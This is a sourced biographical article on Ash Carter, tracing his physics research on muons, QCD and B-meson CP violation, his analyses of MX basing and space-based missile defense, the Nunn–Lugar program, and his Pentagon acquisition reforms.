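# Ash Carter: physicist, weapons analyst, US Secretary of Defense and Belfer Center director

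## Education and work in physics, 1972–1980

Ashton B. Carter (1954–2022) was an American physicist and defense official who served as the 25th US Secretary of Defense, under President Barack Obama. He took a doctorate in theoretical physics in 1979, left the field the following year, and spent most of the rest of his career moving between Harvard and the Pentagon, the headquarters of the Department of Defense. His main posts ran as follows, by the curriculum vitae in Harvard Kennedy School's *Ash Carter* (2018) and the official dates in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Ashton B. Carter*:

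- 1975 and 1976: experimental research associate at Fermilab, near Chicago, and then at Brookhaven National Laboratory
- 1976–1979: doctoral student at Oxford, and physics instructor there from 1977
- 1979–1980: research associate in theoretical physics, Rockefeller University, New York
- 1980–1981: Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the agency that advised the US Congress on science and technology from 1972 to 1995
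- 1981–1982: analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense
- 1982–1984: research fellow, Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- 1984–1993: Harvard's Kennedy School, from 1990 as director of its Center for Science and International Affairs
- 1993–1996: Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Policy
- 1996–2009: professor at the Kennedy School
- 2009–2011: Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics
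- October 2011–December 2013: Deputy Secretary of Defense
- February 2015–January 2017: Secretary of Defense
- from 2017: director of his old Harvard center, by then the Belfer Center, and professor of technology and global affairs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Ashton Carter Returns to Kennedy School* (2017)

The secretary of defense runs the department and answers to the president. The deputy secretary ranks second and acts as chief operating officer, in charge of the budget and daily management. Several under secretaries rank below the deputy, each running a large function. In Carter's day, the under secretary for acquisition ranked first among them and third in the department. The job covered developing and buying weapons, equipment and services, and *Physicist Nominated to Lead Pentagon* (Lucibella, 2015) calls it "chief weapons buyer". An assistant secretary ranks lower and runs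 one field of policy, which for Carter included nuclear weapons and relations with the former Soviet states.

### Yale, Fermilab and Brookhaven

Carter entered Yale in 1972 and graduated in 1976 with honors in both physics and medieval history. In *Faculty Career Profile*, a 2006 autobiographical note in Harvard Kennedy School Magazine, he wrote that he saw no relationship between the two. For history, he learned to read medieval script and wrote a thesis on how monks used Latin to describe twelfth-century Flanders. He never took a social science course because he reasoned that he would pick up politics and economics from life, but not linear algebra.

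A Yale professor recruited Carter for an experiment at Fermilab, then home to the world's largest particle accelerator. He remembered it as part of the search for the quark, the constituent of protons and neutrons, but the published work was less direct. In *Production of Prompt Muons in the Forward Direction by 400-GeV Proton Interactions*, Leipuner, Larsen and colleagues (1975), with Carter among the nine authors, counted muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The group fired protons at 400 GeV (billion electronvolts) into copper. Most muons from such collisions come from pions, light unstable particles that the collision produces and that decay in flight. The group was looking for "prompt" muons, which appear at once and might come from something new.

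To separate prompt muons from those produced by pion decay, the experimenters spread the same amount of copper over one, two or three meters. Pions in the looser targets fly farther before the copper stops them, so more decay and the muon count rises. Extending a line through the three counts to infinite density, where no pion would have room to decay, gives the number of prompt muons alone. There were between two and six for every 100,000 pions, depending on energy, or roughly five times what known processes could produce.

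One possible explanation for the surplus was a new particle that decayed through the weak force, which also causes radioactive beta decay. The weak force distinguishes left from right, so muons from such decays should tend to spin one way. *Polarization of Prompt Muons in the Forward Direction by 400-GeV Proton Interactions* (Carter and Adair, 1975) reported a polarization of 0.00 ± 0.10 and concluded that the muons probably had an electromagnetic origin. *The polarization of Prompt Muons Produced at Pt =2.15 GeV/c* (Lauterbach, Adair and colleagues, 1976) reported that a second measurement, at a wider angle, was also consistent with zero, at −0.135 ± 0.20. Carter was a junior member of the team that obtained these results. His undergraduate thesis, which *Yale Scientific* published in October 1975, dealt with the charm quark and the psi, a particle discovered in 1974 that consists of a charm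 quark and its antiquark.

### Oxford and quantum chromodynamics

Carter's default plan was medical school, but he won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for study at Oxford. He used it for a doctorate under Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a theorist who later directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. His subject was quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. In QCD, quarks carry a kind of charge called "color" and attract one another by exchanging gluons, much as electrically charged particles exchange photons. Gluons also carry color, so they pull on each other too, which makes the equations too hard to solve in general.

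There is a way round for some collisions. The strength of the force, α, depends on the momentum Q that the colliding particles exchange, and to a first approximation

α(Q²) ≈ 12π / [(33 − 2n) ln(Q²/Λ²)],

where n is the number of quark types in play and Λ is the energy scale at which the force becomes strong. With four quark types and Λ at 0.2 GeV, α drops from about 0.47 at Q = 1 GeV to 0.19 at 10 GeV. A theorist can then write the answer as a series in powers of α and keep the first few terms, because α² is already down to 0.04. This is perturbation theory, and a collision violent enough to allow it is a "hard" process. Hence the title of Carter's thesis, "Hard processes in perturbative QCD".

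A small α is not enough to make the calculation work, because quarks inside a proton can emit gluons that travel almost parallel to them, and the terms for these emissions grow without limit as the quark's mass goes to zero. Physicists deal with these terms by showing that they take the same form in every hard process. The terms then factor out into a description of how quarks share the proton's momentum, which experimenters can measure in one process and use in another, and physicists can calculate the rest. Carter and Llewellyn Smith (1980), in *Perturbative QCD in a Covariant Gauge*, worked this out in detail for the moments of structure functions, which are weighted averages of this momentum distribution.

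Carter later described his doctoral work as finding a way to solve the equations in special circumstances, so that experiments could test the theory. This describes the method fairly, though readers could take it to mean that he invented the method. Theorists in many places were extending perturbative QCD at the time, and he and Llewellyn Smith presented their calculation as "starting from familiar techniques" and showing where known features of the theory came from.

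### The papers with Sanda

At Rockefeller, Carter turned to CP violation. Physicists use C for the operation that swaps particles with antiparticles and P for the one that swaps left and right. Applying both, written CP, turns a left-handed electron into a right-handed positron (Kirkby and Nir, *CP Violation in Meson Decays*, 2005). If CP made no difference anywhere in physics, matter and antimatter would obey identical laws. They very nearly do, but in 1964 experimenters found a small exception, the first evidence of CP violation, in neutral kaons, which are particles that contain a strange quark or antiquark. For the next 37 years, nobody had compelling evidence of it anywhere else.

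In 1973 the Japanese theorists Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa proposed an explanation. With six types of quark, the numbers that govern how one type turns into another can include a complex phase, an angle that changes sign between matter and antimatter. The phase affects the rate of a process only when a particle can reach the same final state by more than one route. Quantum mechanics adds the amplitudes of the routes before squaring them, and the phase determines whether they reinforce or cancel.

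The B meson, which contains a bottom quark or antiquark, looked promising. In *CP Noninvariance in the Decays of Heavy Charged Quark Systems*, Bander, Silverman and Soni (1979) had calculated its asymmetries, meaning the difference between the decay rates of particle and antiparticle divided by their sum. Anthony Ichiro Sanda, then a theorist at Rockefeller, concluded from their results that the effect was too small to measure. He wanted an asymmetry of at least 10%, or 55 decays of one kind for every 45 of the other.

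His two routes exist because a neutral B meson can turn into its antiparticle and back. It may decay directly, or it may first change into an anti-B and then decay. The direct route leaves a kaon and the detour leaves an antikaon, and routes with different final states do not interfere. Sanda recalled in a 2002 lecture, *The Search for Gold in Beauty Decays*, that he saw how to get around this while supervising a school mathematics test, with about five minutes left. Detectors register short-lived and long-lived kaons, each a mixture of kaon and antikaon. Only the short-lived one normally decays into a pair of pions. An experimenter who sees that pair cannot tell, even in principle, which route the B meson took, so the routes interfere. Sanda (2012), in *The B factories revolution*, compares this to light passing through two slits.

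The arithmetic is short. Leave out the overall decay, which affects both routes alike. After a time t the direct route has amplitude cos(Δm·t/2) and the detour has i·e^(iφ)·sin(Δm·t/2), where Δm sets the pace of the oscillation and φ is the CP-violating phase. Squaring the sum gives a rate in proportion to

1 − sin φ · sin(Δm·t).

For a meson that began as an anti-B, φ changes sign, so the minus becomes a plus. The size of the asymmetry is therefore sin φ · sin(Δm·t), and the Kobayashi–Maskawa model does not require φ to be small. The overall sign depends on how the final state behaves under CP.

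In *CP Nonconservation in Cascade Decays of B Mesons*, Carter and Sanda (1980) predicted asymmetries of 2% to 20% if two parameters, then unknown, fell in a favorable range. These parameters govern how readily a bottom quark turns into a charm or an up quark. A "cascade" is a chain of decays, such as a B meson that yields a kaon that yields pions. Their longer paper, *CP violation in B-meson decays* (1981), compared the same 2% to 20% with effects of 0.01% to 0.1% in earlier work on the model. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Bander and colleagues had already mentioned asymmetries of around 20% for certain rare decays, such as a charged B going to a kaon and an eta meson. Carter and Sanda's contribution was to predict large asymmetries in decays that B mesons undergo often.

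Sanda said that he had the idea and first computed the asymmetry himself, then went to Carter, "a freshly arrived research associate", and that the two made the proposal together. Carter's name comes first on both papers, but theorists usually list authors alphabetically. Sanda gave this account more than twenty years later and was describing his own discovery, so it should be treated with some caution. Carter left no conflicting account and wrote only that the paper he was proudest of concerned time-reversal invariance, the question of whether the laws of physics work equally well backwards. That fits his work with Sanda, since in standard theory a violation of CP entails a violation of time reversal.

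### From the prediction to the 2001 measurements

After a seminar at CERN in 1980, Sanda began to work with Ikaros Bigi, and they noticed a flaw in the proposal. Carter and Sanda's broad class of decays combined final states of opposite CP, which have asymmetries of opposite sign. Each additional neutral pion, for example, flips the sign. If the two kinds were equally common, the asymmetries would cancel. Bigi and Sanda instead chose a single clean decay, of a B meson into a short-lived kaon and a psi, the particle from Carter's Yale thesis. Only about one B meson in ten thousand decays this way. But the statistical significance of an asymmetry a in N events grows as a√N, so a decay with five times the asymmetry can be 25 times rarer and give the same significance.

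Measuring the asymmetry took two decades. Colliders make B mesons in pairs, and the asymmetry averages out unless experimenters know which of the pair decayed first. In existing machines the mesons traveled only about 20 micrometers, too short to tell. In 1987 the experimentalist Pier Oddone suggested colliding electrons and positrons of unequal energy, which would send the pair forward and increase the distance to about 200 micrometers. Laboratories in California (SLAC) and Japan (KEK) began to build such colliders in 1994, when Carter was an assistant secretary of defense.

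The teams published their results together in August 2001, each using more than 30 million pairs of B mesons. They reported sin 2β, the sin φ in the formula. Physics Today's *B-Decay Experiments Show Clear Violation of CP Symmetry* (2001) gives 0.59 ± 0.15 for BaBar, the California experiment, and 0.99 for Belle, the Japanese one, with nearly the same uncertainty. The two values disagree somewhat. Their combined value is 0.79 ± 0.1, which is far from zero, compared with a theoretical expectation of 0.7 ± 0.2.

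This confirmed the mechanism and the claim that the effect could be large. It did not directly test the 2–20% figure, which referred to a broader set of decays and relied on a guess that the top quark's mass was 20 to 30 GeV. The actual mass is about 172 GeV, and Sanda notes that the wrong value made their estimate much too low. The unknown parameters could have made the asymmetry as weak as in kaons, but they turned out to be close to the best case.

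The result is good evidence that the young Carter could help carry a difficult calculation from stated assumptions to a number that strangers checked on two separate machines. It is little evidence of how he would do as an official, because a secretary of defense has to act on assumptions that informed people dispute, about adversaries who react to what he does, and he can't repeat a decision to test it.

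### Leaving physics

Carter had expected to stay in physics. In the 2006 note, he credits older colleagues with changing his course. Physicists in his field traced its origins to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and many senior figures had since worked on both military technology and its control. They believed the next generation had a duty to stay involved. Several of them, whom he does not name, urged him to take a year's leave and join a team that OTA was assembling to study how to protect a new nuclear missile from a Soviet first strike.

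In a magazine essay, *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, Carter (2017) writes that these people were proud of the bomb because they believed it had ended one world war and deterred another. Their knowledge of it also gave them a deep respect for its risks, so they worked on reconnaissance satellites that could verify arms agreements and on containment vessels for reactors. Carter concluded that people cannot stop the advance of knowledge but can steer it, and that those who understand a technology therefore have an obligation to help. Much later, as secretary of defense, he used this argument to justify the offices he set up to bring technologists into the Pentagon.

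Carter also warns that if technologists stay away, politicians and judges without much technical background will make the choices for them. This part of his argument is weaker. Physicists can establish whether a missile shelter would survive an attack, but one of Carter's own examples is the truck drivers whom driverless vehicles will put out of work, and engineers have no special authority on who should bear that loss.

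In both accounts, Carter is recalling his reasons decades later, after a successful career, and the dates are slightly imprecise. The note dates the invitation to 1979, while the curriculum vitae lists him at Rockefeller until 1980 and at OTA from 1980 to 1981. He had already left for Washington when the longer paper with Sanda appeared in April 1981, and he never returned to physics research.

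## Nuclear weapons studies, Harvard and the Soviet arsenal, 1980–2009

### Where to put the MX

A study of the MX, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with ten warheads, drew Carter out of physics. Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten American ones in fixed silos, so the Air Force needed somewhere safer for the MX. President Jimmy Carter, no relation, had chosen to hide 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in the southwestern desert. To be sure of destroying them all, an attacker would have to hit every shelter, using at least 23 warheads for each missile.

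Carter recalled in Harvard Kennedy School Magazine that OTA's team had to examine every alternative. At one point he looked into keeping the 200,000-pound missiles permanently in the air under balloons of 14 million cubic feet. According to his Harvard Kennedy School curriculum vitae, he wrote the chapters on aircraft, mobile launchers, missile defense and "launch under attack", which means firing the missiles before the incoming warheads land. He and Theodore Postol wrote the chapter on command and communications.

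In the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), the team concluded that five basing schemes appeared feasible, but each had serious risks, high costs or other large drawbacks, and none was likely to protect the missile much before 1990. The choice depended on how much weight one gave to cost, speed, arms control and other factors, and the office left that judgment to Congress.

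The Reagan administration dropped the desert shelters, and in 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended putting the MX into existing silos, where it would be as vulnerable as the missiles already there. In GBH's *Interview with Ashton Carter, 1987*, Carter called this a "sad and pathetic end" to the search for a way to base the missile. He said he could understand why Soviet planners might take the MX for a first-strike weapon, since the United States seemed so little concerned with whether the missile would survive an attack.

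Carter came away with a low opinion of the analysis behind some major policies and decided to change careers. In 1981 he joined the Pentagon's systems analysis office, where he covered nuclear forces, missile defense, satellites and command systems. He liked the work but felt stifled so far down in the bureaucracy. After a year he left for MIT.

### The 1984 paper on missile defense

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". According to *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989), Reagan made the decision without consulting his cabinet or the Defense and State departments. The Pentagon then gathered more than 50 scientists and engineers to assess the idea and plan the research, according to the cover letter to the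 Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). OTA expected Congress to want its own assessment and hired Carter to write a first paper.

The new idea was to attack missiles in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while the rocket motors burn. A burning rocket is hot, easy to see and fairly fragile. It still carries all its warheads, so one hit can stop ten of them, and a hit any time before the motors stop will make them fall far short. Once the motors stop, a small vehicle called a "bus" releases the warheads one by one, along with any decoys, and the defense has many more objects to deal with. But a boost-phase defense has only a few minutes to act and has to work from space, over enemy territory.

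In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) used the MX missile to show how an opponent could shorten the time a boost-phase defense has to attack. The MX's three stages burn for about 55, 55 and 60 seconds and carry it to 200 km, but it was not designed with such a defense in mind. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a rocket of about the same size, with 25% less payload, could burn out in less than a minute at 80 to 90 km. The air at that height is still thick enough to stop X-ray lasers, one of the proposed weapons, from reaching the rocket. Besides the lost payload, the faster burn has another disadvantage for the attacker. The air at 90 km is too thick for releasing warheads accurately or for using light decoys, so the bus that releases them needs another 10 to 15 seconds higher up, where the defense can see it. Carter proposed dividing the warheads among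 several small buses, which would give the defense several targets instead of one.

For weapons that can reach into the atmosphere, the damage comes from lost time. Carter worked this through for a satellite carrying a 20-megawatt chemical laser and a 10-meter mirror. Even a perfect beam spreads, by an angle of about 1.2 times the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror:

1.2 × 2.7 micrometers / 10 meters ≈ 0.32 microradians.

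At 4,000 km this makes a spot 1.3 meters wide, and 20 megawatts over that spot is 1.5 kilowatts per square centimeter. Carter assumed that a solid-fuel rocket could absorb 10 kilojoules per square centimeter before it failed, so the laser would have to hold the spot on it for 6.6 seconds. At 2,000 km, which he took as the average range, the spot has a quarter of the area, so 1.7 seconds would be enough.

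An MX-type rocket burns for 180 seconds. The defense loses the first 30 while it confirms the warning and waits for the rocket to climb, which leaves 150 seconds, enough for one laser to destroy about 90 rockets. About 15 lasers could destroy the 1,400 ICBMs the Soviet Union then had if it launched them all at once. But satellites do not stay over one country, and Carter estimated that only three of 32 orbital positions, or one in 10.7, would be within range at any moment, so the defense would need 160 laser satellites (15 × 10.7).

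Fast-burning rockets would give the lasers only 20 to 40 seconds, which raised Carter's estimate from 160 satellites to between 800 and 1,600. He compared the shorter time with 200 seconds, although he had used 150 seconds to reach the figure of 160. On his own assumptions, the range should be about 600 to 1,200. Carter warned readers that the designs were illustrative and the precise numbers were not significant. The correction does not affect his point that a modest change to the rocket forces the defender to build hundreds more satellites.

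The defender could also respond, by building brighter lasers. Lasers 100 times brighter would cut the fleet needed against ordinary rockets to 20 or 30 satellites. Carter saw no fundamental technical reason why such a laser couldn't be built, but it would have to be about ten million times brighter than the one the Air Force carried on its test aircraft. He estimated that supplying the fuel would take roughly 1,000 space shuttle flights for every 1,000 Soviet missiles, while the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. His estimate fits his numbers only if one laser in 32 is in range, as would happen if the Soviet Union bunched its missiles in one region. If the missiles were spread out, the fuel would take about a third as many flights.

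Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He reasoned that cities are fragile, that every proposed weapon had known countermeasures which the Soviet Union would surely use, and that bombers and cruise missiles would get around the shield. He was less categorical about partial defenses, such as one meant to protect American missiles or disrupt a small attack. He called the case for them controversial and asked for a precise statement of the goal. He also argued that the hardest task was combining the lasers into a system that would survive attack and cost less than the measures to defeat it.

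### The dispute over the paper

Senator Larry Pressler released the paper on April 24, 1984, and the next day OTA's director, John Gibbons, read long passages to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On June 4 Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft asked Gibbons to withdraw it, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Warner (1984) gives the fullest hostile account in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published that November. Warner reported technical criticism from the SDI office's study team, Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the physicist Robert Jastrow with two colleagues, but did not describe any of the errors they found.

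Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critique to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the study and told him not to withdraw it. Warner objected that none was neutral, since all were unsympathetic to strategic defense and Townes had opposed SDI in public.

This point has some merit. Carter had thanked Kent by name in the paper, and years earlier, according to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent had led a Pentagon study that found that offensive weapons dominated the nuclear balance. But an expert who has studied a question usually has a view on it. Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and the Reagan Pentagon trusted his judgment enough to set up the Townes Panel on the MX in 1981, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*.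 The Heritage Foundation was not neutral either, having published its own case for space weapons earlier in 1984. The reviewers' support is decent evidence that the paper had no disabling error, though it would be better evidence if one of them had favored SDI.

The charge about secrets is harder to dismiss. Carter had a high security clearance, and the Livermore laboratory had briefed him on its X-ray laser, which is powered by a nuclear explosion. By Warner's account, Carter and his OTA manager, Peter Sharfman, showed a draft to an Army official, who told them on April 10 that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office. Carter and Sharfman never asked the SDI office for clearance and apparently did not consult the Energy Department. A Livermore scientist complained that Carter had published protected ideas. Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate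 Ethics Committee to investigate. The FBI declined to act without a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies involved.

Carter held that the important physics was well known and that classified details made no difference at such an early stage. For the X-ray laser, whose wavelength was secret, he used a round number and calculated the best performance that the laws of physics would allow. That method was reasonable, but he had been told that two offices had a claim on his material, and he should have asked them. It is impossible to tell from Warner's account whether any real secret got out, because the Pentagon was reluctant to identify the passages in public.

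Later events have mostly supported the paper. After five years of SDI, Lakoff and York judged that a comprehensive defense would not be available in the foreseeable future, though they drew heavily on Carter's study, so their judgment is not fully independent. A writer in The Washington Times (2018) disagreed, arguing that Brilliant Pebbles, a later SDI design for a swarm of small interceptors that would collide with missiles, could have gone into orbit during the Clinton administration. But its planners had given up on stopping a full Soviet attack, and Carter had not ruled out limited defenses of that sort.

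In his 2017 essay on the atomic scientists, Carter summarized this work more bluntly and less accurately, recalling that he had evaluated Star Wars "for the Pentagon" and concluded that it wouldn't work. According to the paper's preface and his own 2006 note, he wrote it under contract to OTA, an agency of Congress. The slip matters a little because the Pentagon tried to have the paper withdrawn.

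### Harvard and the Nunn–Lugar program

At the Kennedy School, Carter rose from assistant professor to full professor in four years. He co-edited *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), on how governments control their nuclear forces. The American Physical Society gave him an award for explaining the physics of the arms race. As director of the school's Center for Science and International Affairs, he brought the environmental and technology policy programs into the center and raised almost $3 million beyond its usual income. He began working with Perry, one of the three 1984 reviewers, who by then co-directed a similar center at Stanford.

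In November 1991, with the Soviet Union weeks from its end, Carter and three colleagues published *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of who would control the arsenal as the country broke up. No nuclear power had done so before. Carter worried that new governments, mutineers, terrorists or ordinary criminals might acquire the weapons. That month a proposal by Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin for $1 billion in aid had collapsed, because few in Congress wanted to vote money for a recent enemy. Carter briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar on the study and helped them draft a narrower bill. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in December. It allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons.

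When Bill Clinton made Aspin secretary of defense in 1993, with Perry as deputy, they asked Carter to join them. He worked at the Pentagon without pay for more than five months while he waited for the Senate to confirm him. Some senators accused him of acting as an official before he was one. He later admitted that he almost surely had at least once, by signing a document that could pass for an order. The Senate confirmed him in July, and as assistant secretary he ran the program he had helped to design.

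Three of the new states besides Russia had long-range nuclear weapons on their soil:

| Country | Strategic warheads inherited (approximate) | Last warheads left for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | November 1996 |

In November 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for more than twenty bombs. Several thousand shorter-range weapons had gone back to Russia by May 1992, before Carter took office, so he can claim no credit as an official for their return.

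The Department of Defense's biography describes Carter as responsible for the program that removed and eliminated the weapons. The Wire China's *Ash Carter on the Pentagon's Lonely Pivot to Asia* says, more accurately, that he "helped oversee" the removal. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk settled the terms for Ukraine in January 1994, and Russia took the warheads back. Nunn–Lugar money paid for much of the equipment and for destroying missiles and silos, which made it easier for poor governments to agree. The program succeeded by any ordinary measure, since three countries gave up every warhead and no warhead theft ever came to light.

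Some people, including the political scientist John Mearsheimer, thought at the time that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Russia might one day attack, that Ukraine could not hold it off with conventional forces, and that no Western country would promise to fight for it. In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke the pledge when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

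In 1993 Ukraine had nuclear warheads on its territory but Moscow held the launch codes, so the usual argument is that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. Steven Miller, one of Carter's co-authors on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, argued against a Ukrainian bomb in the same issue as Mearsheimer. Ukraine might have been able to build a deterrent even without the codes, because its factories had built some of the missiles and its engineers could probably have got around the locks in time. But they would then have needed to maintain warheads that only Russia knew how to service, with a collapsing economy and no Western aid, while Russia had every reason to attack before they finished. It is not obvious that taking this risk would have left Ukraine safer.

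### Preventive defense and its hard edge

Carter left the Pentagon in 1996 and returned to Harvard. He and Perry, by then a former secretary of defense, set up a joint Harvard–Stanford project and published *Preventive Defense* (1999). They argued that the end of the Cold War gave the United States a chance to stop the next great threats from forming, but that it was focusing on lesser crises such as Bosnia and Haiti. The dangers they listed were a chaotic and embittered Russia, loose Soviet weapons, a hostile China, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological arms, and terrorism on a new scale inside the United States. Their model was Nunn–Lugar, which had dealt with weapons at the source and with the owners' consent. The success of a preventive policy is hard to prove, because nobody can show what would have happened without it.

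Carter's warning about terrorism came true soonest. Late in 1998 he and two coauthors, the former CIA director John Deutch and the historian Philip Zelikow, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a catastrophic attack would divide American history into a before and an after, and that the government might respond with wider surveillance and detention. They asked for a national center to combine intelligence on terrorism. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came less than three years later, and in 2004 the government created a center along broadly similar lines. The three were right about the scale of the attack and its political aftermath, but they had worried most about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the hijackers used airliners.

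Carter's support for prevention without consent extended to proposing a military strike on North Korea. He had been responsible for military planning during the 1994 crisis over its nuclear program, and for much of that year he believed the odds of a terrible war were at least even. From 1998 to 2000 he served part-time as Perry's deputy in a review of policy toward the country, and traveled to Pyongyang. In June 2006, as North Korea prepared to test a long-range missile, he and Perry proposed in *The Washington Post* that the United States warn it to stop and, if it refused, destroy the missile on its launch pad with a conventional cruise missile fired from a submarine. They reasoned that North Korea would not attack the South in retaliation, because the resulting war would end the regime.

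Vice President Dick Cheney answered that anyone who launches strikes on another country had better be ready to fire more than one shot. Other critics pointed out that Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, so South Koreans would suffer if the regime retaliated, and that a missile test was a weak justification for an act of war. The Bush administration did not take the advice. North Korea launched the missile in early July, and it failed within about a minute. Carter and Perry repeated their argument in *Time* a few days later. The failed launch doesn't prove either side right, but it does show that the danger was less immediate than the proposal implied. Carter's training could not help him forecast whether North Korea would hold back after a strike, and a wrong forecast would have meant the kind of war he had thought likely in 1994.

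Carter also worked as an adviser throughout this period. Harvard Kennedy School lists him as having been, from 1998 to 2009, a senior partner at Global Technology Partners, which advised on defense and technology investments, and a consultant to Goldman Sachs. He sat on the boards or advisory boards of MITRE, Draper Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and on several government panels. The list doesn't include fees, and some of the positions were probably unpaid. MITRE, Draper and Lincoln got most of their funding from government contracts, many of them with the Pentagon, where he became chief weapons buyer in 2009.

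## Weapons buying, budgets, war and personnel decisions at the Pentagon, 2009–2017

Carter returned to the Pentagon in April 2009 as its chief weapons buyer. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought the department was supplying its troops far too slowly.

### Armored trucks for Afghanistan

By July 2008, homemade bombs accounted for about 75% of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Pentagon had responded in February 2007 with the MRAP, a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts outward. MRAPs suited Iraq's roads but were too big for many Afghan tracks, so in September 2008 commanders asked for a lighter version, the M-ATV.

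Carter therefore inherited both the request and the method, which was to buy only designs that needed no new technology. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) describes what followed. Five manufacturers supplied trucks for testing, and in June 2009, two months into Carter's term, the Pentagon placed its order with one of them, Oshkosh. The company delivered 46 trucks in July and 1,026 in December. The first trucks reached Afghanistan that December, 15 months after the request. By late August 2010 Oshkosh had delivered 7,488 of the 8,104 on order. Units in Afghanistan had only 4,379 of them, because the trucks needed radios and other equipment after they left the factory and troops at home needed some for training.

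The program's estimated cost was $12.5 billion, or about $1.4 million per truck with equipment and transport. GAO judged it a success and found no major faults, though soldiers complained that the truck was cramped and hard to see out of.

It is less clear how many lives the money saved. Pentagon officials put the casualty rate at 6% for MRAPs and 22% for armored Humvees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP)* (2009). Those figures cover the earlier models and aren't adjusted for where each vehicle drove or how large the bombs were. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan used Army records to compare units as their vehicles changed. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that MRAPs prevented no more deaths than medium-armored vehicles, which cost about a third as much. The Pentagon disputed this. Carter deserves credit for how quickly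 the M-ATV was bought, though the idea wasn't his.

### Better Buying Power

In 2010, the Pentagon spent about $400 billion of its $700 billion budget on contracts, and Gates expected budgets to stop growing. Carter responded that September with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Better Buying Power* (2010), which set out 23 changes to how the department made purchases.

Carter's best-known buying reform was "should-cost" management. Suppose the Army wants 100 trucks, and similar ones have cost $1 million each. Its estimators forecast $100 million, the "will-cost" figure, and the budget provides that much. Carter thought such forecasts were self-fulfilling, because managers expected to spend whatever they had. He required managers to also go through the price piece by piece. If the gearboxes cost $6 million more than another supplier would charge, and the factory's overheads are $4 million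 too high, the trucks should cost $90 million, and the manager bargains toward that. If the final price is $93 million, the Army can spend the other $7 million on something else.

Carter's memo describes a similar, real case. Two shipyards were buying destroyer gears from a subcontractor at more than three times the old price and passing the cost on to the Navy. The Navy took the gears out of the shipyards' contracts, held its own competition for them and saved over $400 million on nine sets.

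He also wanted more contracts that split cost overruns between the government and the company. If a $100 million job ended up costing $110 million, each would pay $5 million of the overrun, and the government would never pay more than $120 million in total. In February 2011 Boeing won a contract of this type, with somewhat different terms, to develop a refueling tanker. By 2016 Boeing had recorded losses of about $1.7 billion on it, according to the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016). Taxpayers avoided most of that cost, but the Air Force had to wait while Boeing corrected design and manufacturing faults.

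Cost growth slowed for a while. On major contracts in development and early production, the Department of Defense calculated that annual cost growth, averaged over five years, fell from 9% in fiscal 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, the lowest in 30 years. Part of that fall came from dropping 2007 and 2008, before Carter arrived, from the average. After allowing for budgets, the department's statisticians found that annual cost growth had fallen by almost two percentage points since 2012. They worked for the office whose performance they were measuring, and their data left out most full-production contracts.

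GAO, which had no such stake, also found an improvement. Its *DOD Weapon Systems Acquisition* put cost growth in systems developed since 2009 at 75% below that of the previous ten years, a difference of $36 billion. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2018) reported that between 2016 and 2017 the estimated cost of programs begun since 2010 fell by $5.6 billion, while that of older programs rose by $60.3 billion. But GAO warned that most cost growth comes after production starts, and many of the newer programs had not yet reached production. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) found that the newer programs' costs were growing too.

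McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, suggests a reason. Studying programs from the mid-1960s to 2009, he found that reforms in 1969 had cut cost growth, but that none of the many changes between 1980 and 2009 had significantly reduced it further. Budget conditions mattered more, because when money is tight, the armed services compete for it by promising unrealistically low costs, and the true costs emerge when budgets recover. McNicol did not test Better Buying Power, which began after his data end. But many of the programs that looked good in 2018 had started in tight years, and defense budgets were rising again by 2019, so the later cost growth is roughly what one would expect from his findings.

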